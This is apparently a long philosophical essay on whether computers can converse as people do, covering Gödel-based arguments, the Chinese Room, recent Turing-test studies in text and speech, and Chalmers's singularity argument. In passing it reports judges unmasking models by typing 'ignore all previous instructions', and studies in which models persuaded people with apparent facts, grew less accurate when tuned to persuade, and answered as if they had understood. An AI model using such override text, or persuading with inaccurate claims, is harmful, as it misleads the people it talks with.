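The third step has a gap. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F itself can prove that much. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that F is consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So, as Chalmers (1995) describes in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, a person who was a consistent machine could follow Gödel's proof and still be unable to establish the consistency needed to conclude that G is true.

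Lucas gives several reasons to think that we can trust our own consistency. People do contradict themselves, but he regards these contradictions as mistakes rather than policy. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could prove any statement. People are more selective, and usually withdraw one of two claims when someone shows them that the claims conflict. He also argues that thought is possible only if we assume our own consistency.

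The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that having to assume something doesn't make it true. A contradiction could also lie so deep in our beliefs that nobody has found it. Lucas mentions that this happened with the common-sense theory of sets, which seemed consistent until logicians found a contradiction in it.

Another difficulty, which the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised in 1967, is that a person has to understand a system thoroughly to write down its Gödel sentence, and a system that matched a human mind might be far too complicated to understand that well. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. An earlier critic, C. H. Whiteley, offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true. His colleagues can assert it without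 contradiction, but nobody would conclude from this that they have a mental faculty he lacks.

### Penrose's second argument

Penrose revived the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. In one version he assumed that if a formal system F captured our reasoning, we could inspect its axioms and rules and see that each leads only to truths. Chalmers objects that F might simulate an entire brain, taking in a statement and eventually outputting "yes" or "no". It needn't contain anything a logician would recognise as a rule of logic.

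Penrose's other version needs no inspection, and Chalmers found it much harder to fault. Simplified, it runs:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures all the mathematical reasoning open to me.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. On this supposition, then, F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F".
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ can't prove that sentence.
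5. But I have just derived it from the supposition that I am F, which is all that F′ has to work with.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, or any other formal system.

Chalmers traces the contradiction to the claim to know that one's reasoning is sound. He shows that this claim causes trouble even for a thinker who isn't a machine. Write B(A) for "I believe A", and let G now be a statement that is true exactly when the thinker doesn't believe it:

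G ↔ not B(G).

The thinker reasons, "If I believed G, I would know that I believed it. I would also believe that I didn't, because that is what G means. My beliefs would then contradict each other. But I know that my beliefs are consistent, so I don't believe G. That is what G means, so G is true." The thinker now believes G, so the thinker's beliefs contradict each other.

This argument doesn't assume that the reasoner is a computer, so it would also apply to an immaterial soul that reasoned this way. Chalmers, who credits Daryl McCullough with suggesting the central idea, concludes that we may well be sound but can't know it beyond all doubt.

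Penrose (1996) replied that thinkers can safely trust themselves if they limit that trust to certain kinds of statement. He imagines a being that only ever asserts that particular programs never stop, and is always right. It can privately believe that all its assertions are true. "I don't believe this statement" doesn't lead it into contradiction, because for this being that isn't a statement about a program never stopping. Penrose compares this with set theory, where mathematicians can reason about sets and sets of sets, but get into contradictions if they reason about the set of all sets.

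The reply shows that self-trust needn't be contradictory. But as Penrose says, the being in the example isn't a computer, since it can solve the halting problem. The difficulty returns for a computer, because "I am consistent" then amounts to saying that a program searching the computer's output for a contradiction would never stop. A consistent computer can't prove this about itself. Penrose would take that as further evidence that mathematicians aren't computers, but it is evidence only if mathematicians have the certainty that a computer would lack. He points out that they trust their methods of proof and that all of science depends on mathematics. That is a good reason for confidence, but a machine can also rely on methods whose consistency it can't prove. According to Rapaport, most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong.

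### From theorems to small talk

Even a successful Gödel argument would be about mathematics, which is far from a conversation about a play. Lucas himself thought that engineers can, or one day will, build a machine to simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour. He denied only that a single machine could simulate every piece. He admitted that the question on which each machine fails is "niggling, even trivial". If a judge asked a talking machine about its Gödel sentence, "It's true if I'm consistent" would be a good answer. Many people who converse well have never heard of Gödel and would have to ask what the question meant.

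A defender needs two further premises to extend the argument from theorems to small talk. The first is that friends use the same faculty to chat that mathematicians use to recognise that G is true. The second is that a machine without that faculty couldn't find suitable remarks in some other way.

Penrose supports the first with an argument from evolution. Our remote ancestors never needed advanced logic, so natural selection could hardly have given them a special algorithm for it. He thinks selection favoured a general quality of understanding, which was useful for many things and happens to work for mathematics too. If so, we probably use it in conversation as well. But a general ability can also be computational, as with a program that learns from text on every subject and isn't built specially for logic.

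For the second premise, Penrose says that a computer without genuine understanding will usually "eventually be found out" if the questioning is sensitive enough. He was replying to the philosopher Tim Maudlin, whose *Between The Motion And The Act* (1995) argued, by Penrose's account, that some program could produce everything a person ever says or does, because it is all finite. Penrose answers that storing a reply to every possible question, as in the giant table of conversations, would take exponentially more memory than the person has. He adds that whoever filled in correct answers to hard mathematical questions would need to understand them.

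Penrose is right that stored replies are a hopeless method, but there are others. He would have to show that every program without understanding must be impossibly large or eventually make a mistake. Gödel's theorem can't help with that, because it is about what a system can prove in unlimited time, not how large a program must be to hold a conversation.

### Bringsjord's case for hypercomputing minds

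Selmer Bringsjord, a professor of cognitive science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, believes that people hypercompute, meaning that they process information in ways that yield results no Turing machine can. Bringsjord (2009), in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, begins with the functions that turn whole numbers into whole numbers. Turing machines can compute infinitely many of these, but the uncomputable ones form a larger infinity. Mathematicians still reason about the uncomputable ones, using formal languages that, he says, Turing machines can't represent directly. In a podcast interview, Multiverses' *Hypercomputation*, he recalls asking the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky how minds could have found out so much about the uncomputable functions if they are confined to the tiny fraction that are computable.

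One answer is that proving something about a function is different from computing the function. The proof that no program can solve the halting problem takes only a paragraph, and a program can check that proof even though it can't solve the halting problem. Mathematicians who study infinite sets likewise write finite proofs.

Bringsjord also has a more practical argument. Software developers often have to judge whether two differently written programs do the same job. No Turing machine can decide this for every pair of programs, and he doubts that developers succeed only by luck. But developers need to judge only the pairs they come across, which people have usually tried to make readable, and they still make mistakes. To outdo a Turing machine, they would have to be right about every pair, including programs too long for anyone to read.

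In 2006 Bringsjord and seven colleagues published an argument based on the busy beaver problem, which is to find the largest number of ones that a Turing machine with n states can print on a blank tape before it stops. No program can work this out for every n. They assumed that if people can solve the problem for one value of n, they can eventually solve it for the next, and therefore for all of them. That is a very large assumption, given that researchers settled the five-state case only in 2024, with a computer-checked proof.

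Bringsjord's evidence is nearly all about mathematics and logic. In 2012 he and two co-authors wrote that he had long ago conceded that machines will pass the Turing test, though he gave no date. The 2009 paper does cite Descartes's prediction about machines as evidence for hypercomputation, and half of that prediction is about speech. But Bringsjord explains the evidence entirely in terms of mathematics, and since he expects machines to pass the Turing test, he can hardly expect the half about speech to hold for ever. His argument against the Singularity is separate and concerns what computers could build. So the best-known defender of hypercomputing minds doesn't need the premise that computers can't match human conversation, and seems to reject it.

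Rapaport wrote his defence of AI as one side of a planned debate book with Bringsjord. He finds no generally accepted logical proof that any part of thinking is uncomputable, and he thinks there may never be one, because a proof needs an exact definition of its subject and "cognition" is an informal notion. A critic would have to define some essential mental ability far more precisely than conversation is defined, then show that no Turing machine could have it.

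Rapaport discusses an example of insight from the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who asks how the numbers of corners, edges and faces change when one corner is sliced off a convex solid with flat faces, and how we know. A cube loses one corner and gains three, along with three edges and one face, so it ends up with ten corners, fifteen edges and seven faces. Most people would work this out by picturing the cut. Sloman argues that digital computers can't reproduce this way of discovering things. Rapaport replies that they don't have to, so long as they can reach the same results by computation. For example, a program that stores the solid as a list of coordinates can count its corners, edges and faces.

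### Conversation in the Chinese Room

John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese Room, also separates results from how a speaker reaches them. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese through a slot. The characters are meaningless shapes to him, but he uses the book to look up which shapes to write in reply. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a fluent speaker.

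The man doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and a computer running the same instructions has nothing he lacks. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. The best-known objection, the Systems Reply, is that the man is only one part of the room. Rapaport compares him to a computer's processor, which can add numbers only together with a program. In the same way, the man and the book together might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

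Intuitions about this differ, and the example makes them less reliable by leaving out how much calculation is involved. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly that many multiplications for each token. A man who did one a second would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single token. We have no experience of such a system, so it is hard to say with confidence what it would understand.

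Searle may be right about understanding, but his story matters to the argument from conversation because it begins by assuming a program that converses perfectly. He needs that assumption, since clumsy answers from the room would show only that its rulebook was badly written.

In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, the computer scientist Bishop combines the Chinese Room with Penrose's argument about insight and an argument of his own about consciousness. His own argument starts from the fact that a computer running a program once passes through a definite series of states. A cup of tea also passes through a series of states, and someone could match the two series one by one, so in this sense the tea has carried out the same run of the program. If the run were enough to produce a conscious sensation in the computer, it would also produce one in the tea and in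 almost everything else. Bishop thinks we should reject that conclusion, and therefore also the idea that running a program can produce consciousness.

Chalmers and others have criticised this argument. One common answer is that a program also determines what would have happened if the input had been different. A talking machine would reply differently if you said "That bad?" instead of "I thought so too", but the pairing with the tea covers only the words you actually said.

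Bishop infers a "humanity gap" from the three arguments together. On this view, a person working with AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone, however good it becomes, so there will be no Singularity. But this doesn't follow from the arguments about consciousness and understanding. A person would add something to the partnership only if understanding led to better answers, and in the Chinese Room the answers are already perfect.

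Bishop's own example of "artificial stupidity" is more relevant. In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other's prices until an out-of-print biology book about flies cost $23,698,655.93. Any bookseller would have noticed the error, so the programs' lack of understanding was plain, but a better program could have avoided it by checking the price against similar books. Bishop takes such episodes as a warning that machines can do serious harm without understanding anything, especially if they control weapons.

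### Having no wish to talk

In *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, Braga and Logan (2017) argue that computers never created language because they have no need or desire to communicate. They also list traits they think machines can't have, including curiosity, imagination, values and humour. In *Can Computers Become Conscious, an Essential Condition for the Singularity?*, Logan (2017) extends the argument about language to consciousness, reasoning that computers have no emotions and therefore no social needs or wish to talk. Without that wish they can't develop speech, and without speech they can't talk silently to themselves. Logan thinks that being aware of one's thoughts is basically listening to this inner speech, and concludes that computers can't be aware of their thoughts. In Logan's view, an intelligence without that awareness could never compete with a human one.

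The argument is weakest where it infers that something with no wish to talk has no language. The wish to talk may well explain why our ancestors invented language, but a speaker today doesn't have to invent it. Children learn language from other people, and language models learn it from what people have written.

Inner speech is also less of an obstacle than it seems. Logan borrows Ned Block's distinction between *phenomenal* consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, and *access* consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding speech. Logan places inner speech under access consciousness. But a program that writes down intermediate results and works from them makes information available in this way, whether or not it feels anything. Rapaport expects access consciousness to be computable and treats only the phenomenal kind as a possible exception.

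Logan's final argument is that emotion helps people to reason, decide and learn, as the neurologist Antonio Damasio found. This is a good reason to think that a person without emotions would reason badly, but it doesn't show that a machine would. Logan cautiously calls the conclusion a belief, because people once "proved" that heavy machines couldn't fly. Braga and Logan also accept that a different kind of Singularity could happen without duplicating human intelligence.

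### A difference that shows, or one that doesn't

Chalmers separates what it would take to simulate human behaviour from what it would take to produce conscious awareness, two questions that these arguments tend to run together. Penrose thinks computation isn't enough for either. In his Chinese Room argument, Searle grants that computation could be enough for behaviour but denies that it is enough for awareness. Chalmers thinks the right computation would produce both, though it wouldn't explain why awareness comes with it.

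Anyone who thinks that a special faculty keeps machines from conversing as people do therefore faces a dilemma. The play presumably bored the friend outside the theatre, and the boredom helped to produce "The costumes were lovely." If only real feeling or real understanding could produce such a remark, a machine without it should fail somewhere. It might miss the hint, or talk sensibly for ten minutes but make no sense after an hour. Penrose accepts this consequence, since he expects good questions to expose the machine. But then the claim can be tested, and it gets weaker each time a machine passes the kind of questioning that was supposed to expose it.

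A defender could instead say that the difference shows only in activities other than conversation. Bringsjord holds roughly this view, with mathematics as the activity.

The faculty might also make no visible difference in conversation, either because it has no effect on what people say or because a machine could arrive at the same remarks by another route. The machine might then have no idea what a play is and feel nothing about the person it was talking to, which would matter a great deal to anyone who thought of it as a friend. But it would still say "The costumes were lovely", and the other person would still take that to mean "no". If it could also design better computers without the faculty, lacking it wouldn't by itself rule out the Singularity.

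## How well machines now converse

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith reviewed half a century of conversational machines, from the 1960s chatbot ELIZA to Siri and Alexa, and wrote that engineers had achieved "nothing close to dialogue emulation". Most people who had tried to chat with Siri would have agreed. By 2025, judges who typed to a person and a language model side by side could no longer reliably tell the person from the model. Machines still do worse when they have to speak aloud, interrupt at the right moment or piece together a request spread over several turns.

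### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used the arrangement Turing described. A judge has two chat windows, one to a person and one to a machine, and both try to convince the judge they are human. After five minutes the judge decides which one is the person, so a machine that nobody can tell from a person should win about half the time. This is harder for the machine than chatting with a judge alone, because the judge can compare it with a real person. Older language models lost this kind of test more than 90% of the time.

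The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games, and a typical conversation had eight messages. The basic instructions told every language model to convince the judge that it was human and included some recent news. In some games, the instructions also described the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

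| System | Students | Prolific | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA serves as a check on the judges. It follows a short list of hand-written rules, mostly for turning a remark back into a question, so if judges couldn't spot it, we would suspect that they weren't trying. They spotted it in about three out of four games. When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges chose it over the real person almost as often as they chose real people over ELIZA. Something about GPT-4.5 struck them as more human than the real person, so they weren't just guessing in those games.

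Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how. This is a fair criticism of their social judgement, but it matters less for the question of what computers can do, since a paragraph of instructions is just more input. Jones and Bergen add that engineers could train a model to behave this way without instructions.

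Five minutes is short, so they repeated the test with a fifteen-minute limit. The 205 participants, recruited through Prolific, played 396 games, and a typical conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges picked GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer, whereas Penrose expected sensitive questioning to expose a machine eventually. But fifteen minutes with an untrained judge is a mild form of the questioning he had in mind.

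*Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figures of five minutes and 70%, often mistaken for the pass mark, come from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. He thought an average judge would then have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The prediction came true roughly 25 years late, when judges who faced GPT-4.5 with its persona were right 27% of the time.

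### What the judges went by

A common objection is that short tests reward style and that people are easy to fool. The judges' explanations partly support this. They mentioned linguistic style, such as a typo or a casual phrase, more than any other kind of reason. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Not knowing something any AI would know was one of the better clues that a witness was human.

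This is a serious problem if the Turing test is meant to measure general intelligence, but less of one for open conversation, because small talk is what we want to measure. Jones and Bergen also point out that superficial tricks can't fully explain a win. A machine can lose because of one stiff phrase, but to win it has to seem more human than a real person who is trying to seem human in the other chat window.

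*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the complaint that people are easily fooled, often called the ELIZA effect, is unfair to Turing. It traces the complaint largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA and reinterpreted Turing's test. In any case, gullibility alone would not explain why judges mistook GPT-4.5 for a human more often than ELIZA.

The most accurate judges typed nonsense or wrote things like "ignore all previous instructions". Jones and Bergen aren't sure whether these tactics worked or skilful judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. The models' training data contains a lot of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so answers about such experiences may be easy to imitate.

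### The same test in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a language model to fail in Finland. Much less training data is available in Finnish than in English, and spoken Finnish differs a good deal from what people write in public. In similar games, even Finnish Somalis who grew up in the country had found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority.

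In May 2026, 36 people completed the test. Each judge typed questions and received two answers to each, one from a person and one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the description of the game that the human players had read, and it wrote its own instructions. They added only a rule about length and didn't invent a character for it. This partly answers Bergen's doubt about whether models can work out how to seem human.

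Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 couldn't decide. Those who relied on how the answers were worded did worse than chance. One judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves, then picked an answer as the human one because it lacked a comma and used a colloquial form like "gonna". Judges did somewhat better than chance when they asked about memories, feelings and tastes, and better still when they looked for known weaknesses of language models. So people may be able to learn to tell humans from machines if they stop treating slang as a sign of a human.

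There were so few verdicts that the true accuracy of Finnish judges could plausibly be anything from about a third to two-thirds. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the average judge asked only five questions, and everyone was answering someone else's questions at the same time. The games were also closer to interviews than chats, because the players who answered never asked anything back.

The format comes from sociologists' imitation games, like the one in which Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist. Segersven and Henttonen think passing shows the unspoken knowledge that people usually gain by living in a community, so critics who call it surface mimicry underrate the skill involved. They also cite a 2025 test among rock climbers in which the model failed to pass. It knew the slang and the facts, but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers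 presumably know what fear on a rock face is like and can tell when somebody is making it up. In most of Jones and Bergen's games, by contrast, the judge made small talk about everyday things such as the other person's job, which far more people write about.

### Speaking aloud

Landgrebe and Smith have spoken conversation in mind, and machines have had more trouble with that. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, ran the first Turing test in which both sides speak. Twenty-eight volunteers recorded conversations, mostly 20 to 60 seconds long, with nine leading systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Then 397 people listened to these and to recordings of two people talking, and made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human.

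No system passed. Listeners mistook the machines for people 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

To find out why, the researchers had people rate the recordings on 18 features. The machines were nearly as good as people at remembering what someone had just said and replying logically. They did badly on rhythm, stress and emotion, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. This is almost the reverse of the problem with Descartes's magpie, which could produce the sounds of speech but had nothing to say. The machines' failures seem to come from a lack of suitable training rather than a limit of computation, because breaths and hesitations are as easy to represent in numbers as words are.

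The recordings also left out the timing of replies, which people manage very well. Li and colleagues evened out the pauses between speakers and discarded many human conversations with interruptions because a lot of the systems couldn't handle them. According to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, the usual gap between one speaker and the next is around 200 milliseconds, but it takes at least 600 to find a word and get ready to say it. Listeners therefore have to start preparing a reply while the other person is still talking. Speakers of ten languages all kept gaps of roughly this length, and so did people using sign language.

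Older voice systems couldn't do this because a small separate program had to decide when the user had finished before the large model could start work (Uberti and Malkani, 2026, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*). If the small program guessed too early, it cut the user off, and if it guessed too late, the reply was delayed. In May 2026 OpenAI's voice model still took between 1.1 and 2.3 seconds to produce any sound, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*.

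Two months later the company released a model that listens and speaks at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says the model decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt, and can murmur "mhmm" while the user is still speaking. In conversations of five to ten minutes, people strongly preferred it to OpenAI's own older system, the only one it was compared with. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT‑Live‑1 scored 30 percentage points higher than another predecessor on Full Duplex Bench, a test of how well a model handles pauses, interruptions and listeners' murmurs.

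Several companies have caught up. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, the top five models score at least 97% on a version of that test, and Google's Gemini 4 Live starts speaking after 0.39 seconds. That delay is about twice the usual gap between human speakers and a small fraction of what was normal in the spring. Nobody seems to have repeated Li and colleagues' experiment with the new systems, so we don't know whether they would pass as human.

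Training also affects timing. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) compared two versions of a speech model, only one of which included a collection of fast-moving human conversations in its training. That version replied sooner but was more likely to interrupt when the speaker had only paused. The other version waited until the words made sense as a complete thought.

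Speed can also mislead, because a system that starts talking too readily will answer quickly. The quickest system on the leaderboard, Raon SpeechChat, starts after 0.04 seconds, which no human listener could match. But Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, found that it started talking in 42% of trials in which nobody had asked it anything and the speaker was still going.

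### Speaking up and checking

Peng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a machine will speak up when it should. If a friend says the medicine bottle was empty, so they took some of the neighbour's pills instead, you speak up without being asked. The researchers wrote 40 monologues on everyday subjects and changed one sentence in each. The changed sentence was a question in one version, a false claim in another, and a plan to do something dangerous in another. They played these to speech models from five families.

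The models responded to direct questions and to silence. False claims and dangers had little effect on whether they responded, even when the speaker had said beforehand, "if I say anything that is wrong, please just interrupt me straight away". The researchers then gave two of the models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, ten seconds of silence in which to reply. When the models replied, they challenged the false claim only about 15% of the time and warned of the danger 4% to 7% of the time. They mostly continued with the topic.

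This is a serious failure of conversation. But the experiment covered models with openly available software, not GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live, so it doesn't show whether the leading systems do better. Peng and colleagues also don't know whether the models miss a problem or detect it but fail to act on it. GPT-Live already passes difficult questions to a larger model in the background. Engineers could have that model listen for mistakes and dangers too, which would at least show whether the weakness lies in the design.

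Another way to prevent misunderstanding is to ask. Two people who mean different theatres can sort it out by asking "Sorry, which one?", which linguists call repair. In 2015 the linguist Mark Dingemanse and colleagues found, across twelve languages, that people ask for repair about once every minute and a half. In 2024 the computer scientist Omar Shaikh and colleagues compared language models with people at the same points in conversations. The models checked their understanding and asked for clarification far less often, and tended to reply as if they had understood. Training on people's preferences between replies made this worse. Raters may like an answer better than another question, even when the question would have saved time. A company that wanted a model to ask more could reward it for asking.

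### Losing the thread

Suppose five friends are buying theatre tickets at £30 each, and two of them are students who pay half price. Any current language model can work out the £120 total if one message contains all these facts. If the facts arrive one at a time, the model may calculate £150 from the five friends and the £30 price, then keep that total, or give another wrong one based on it, after the user mentions the students.

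Philippe Laban and colleagues tested this in 2025 by breaking complete tasks into pieces and revealing them over several turns. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) reports that all 15 leading models in the study did worse this way, with performance falling by 39% on average and by more than 60% on some tasks. The models tended to commit to an answer before they had all the information, and often failed to recover even when the user corrected them.

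But the same machine gets the right answer when it receives the same facts in one message, so it can do the calculation. The trouble comes from how it uses the record of the conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that removing a model's earlier replies recovers part of the lost performance on maths problems, because those replies distract the model. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it. It argues that making models bigger won't be enough, and reports that adding a second program to restate the user's request more fully reduces the problem.

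As of September 2026, evidence on whether the weakness is going away is mixed. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that systems that fetch documents before answering were less accurate and less reliable when a question came in pieces. But at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance, and with some ways of fetching documents, gathering the whole conversation into one request removed the gap. A similar problem appears in programming, where *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) found that in 40% to 73% of eight-turn conversations, six models broke something that had worked earlier.

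Very long conversations exceed the amount of text a model can take in. According to Uberti and Malkani, GPT-Live handles this by summarizing the conversation while one copy of the model keeps talking, giving the summary to a second copy, and then switching to that copy without a pause. The user may never notice the switch, but the summary can omit a remark that becomes important later. People also forget such remarks, though probably not the same ones.

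### Hints, sarcasm and changing people's minds

To understand the answer "The costumes were lovely", a listener has to take a hint. In 2024 the psychologist James Strachan and colleagues tested language models on short written stories that psychologists use to study how people understand each other, and compared the results with those of 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising irony and understanding indirect requests.

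GPT-4 did worse with stories in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. For example, a woman might call a pair of curtains horrible, not knowing that her friend has just bought them. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could usually work out what the speaker knew but was too cautious to commit to an answer, apparently because of its training. However, the stories are short, and a question directs the reader to the important part. In a real conversation, nobody points out the hints, and tone of voice may be the only sign that "lovely" is sarcastic.

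Researchers have measured persuasion more directly by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues arranged short online debates for 900 people, each against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received a few facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and politics. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time. Without them, it did about as well as a human opponent.

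Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much bigger study the same year, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations with a model changed people's opinions more than reading a fixed message did. Extra training and better instructions made the models more persuasive but also less accurate. The models persuaded people mainly by presenting many facts and apparent facts. This is a rather narrow sort of persuasion, since somebody who wants a favour from a colleague usually relies more on trust and good timing. Both studies make it hard to maintain that machines can't influence people by talking, but they concerned arguments about public questions, so they don't show that a machine could talk someone into a long collaboration.

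### What it means to pass

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) says there is no such thing as "the" Turing test, only various tests that resemble it. He would rather ask whether any system has consistently passed many of them, with many judges. He also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary person chats with the machine and has no reason to doubt it, and aggressive probing, in which an expert looks for its weak points. The judges in San Diego and Finland fall somewhere between these, since they had no special training but knew that one of their two conversation partners was a machine and were trying to catch it.

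Rapaport doesn't think that passing proves intelligence. He thinks AI has not fully succeeded, partly because we can converse with language models but can't trust what they tell us. He is more interested in the fact that people already treat the machines as intelligent, and he warns that passing a test is no reason to take their output at face value. So a pass doesn't show that a machine has whatever faculty people use when they talk, but it is evidence against the claim that no computer could match the results of that faculty, at least in a fifteen-minute written conversation.

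Landgrebe and Smith said in 2019 that Turing's version of the test was not a useful criterion for AGI, so they can't fairly be accused of changing the standard after machines had met it. They asked for a machine that could discuss anything without the other person having to make allowances. Machines now come close to this in short typed exchanges. They are further from it in speech, and none of these experiments tested whether a machine can follow a conversation from someone's face and gestures.

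The tests also involve strangers who will never meet again. A friend remembers what you said months ago, visits when you are ill and minds if you stop calling, none of which a fifteen-minute transcript can show. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) calls the classic test a narrow slice of natural conversation and proposes one with several people and several machines together. That would test more social skill, but still not friendship. OpenAI says more than 150 million people speak to ChatGPT each week, some of them just to chat on the way to work. It also says it is extending its monitoring of users' emotional reliance on the system. People can evidently have some kind of relationship with a talking machine, whether or not it is mutual.

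### Results that could still point beyond computation

A weakness is poor evidence for a non-computational faculty if the same machine can overcome it when the format changes, as happens when scattered facts are gathered into one message. It is also poor evidence if redesign removes most of it within a year, as happened with slow replies. It would be more interesting if several generations of machines kept failing at something people do easily, even with good training and all the relevant information.

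Speech models' failure to speak up about false claims and dangers might turn out to be like this, but someone first has to test the leading systems. Conversations that last for months might too, but no one has yet properly compared those held by machines with human ones. Even then, engineers might only have lacked the right data or design.

The rock climbers' result is perhaps the best candidate so far, because anyone who thinks that conversation draws on felt experience would expect people who have feared falling to recognize a machine that never has. But Finnish judges who asked about feelings and memories did only slightly better than chance against a newer model, and asking about human experiences helped the San Diego judges little. Repeating the climbing test with current models, and with people who have read a great deal about climbing but never climbed, would show whether the judges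 were detecting a lack of feeling or just a lack of detail.

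## Whether an intelligence explosion needs human-level conversation

If part of human conversation stayed beyond every computer, however well trained, there would be no AGI in the full sense. But an intelligence explosion requires machines that can design better machines, and a machine can be good at design without being able to converse like a human.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

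Chalmers calls a machine *AI* if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and *AI+* if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. *AI++* is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

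"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every step also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a shortage of energy or money, a ban, or a lack of interest.

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to copy its workings in software closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behaviour. Such a copy would talk like a person. So if no computer can talk like a person, no computer can run a working copy of a brain, and the argument fails. The argument would still hold if machines lacked only consciousness, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour here.

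He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have some, should manage it faster. This argument gets weaker too, because evolution might have used a physical process that no computer can reproduce.

If everyday conversation lies beyond computation, that would be less of an obstacle to machine learning. The engineer Igor Aleksander objected that nobody could design a mind better than ours without completely understanding our own. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution might take a route quite different from that of human intelligence, so engineers wouldn't need that understanding. A system that became highly skilled at mathematics or programming by such a route might never acquire whatever abilities people use in conversation.

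The second premise requires an "extendible" method, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, through better learning methods and more training, so losing brain emulation would weaken this premise only slightly.

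The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as capable as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never reaches 22%. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains like these run into a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument assumes a minimum gain at every step, though he admits that this assumption is open to question. An inability to converse as well as people do could make the gains shrink if early improvements came from faster code and later ones depended on understanding people.

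### An explosion with a gap in it

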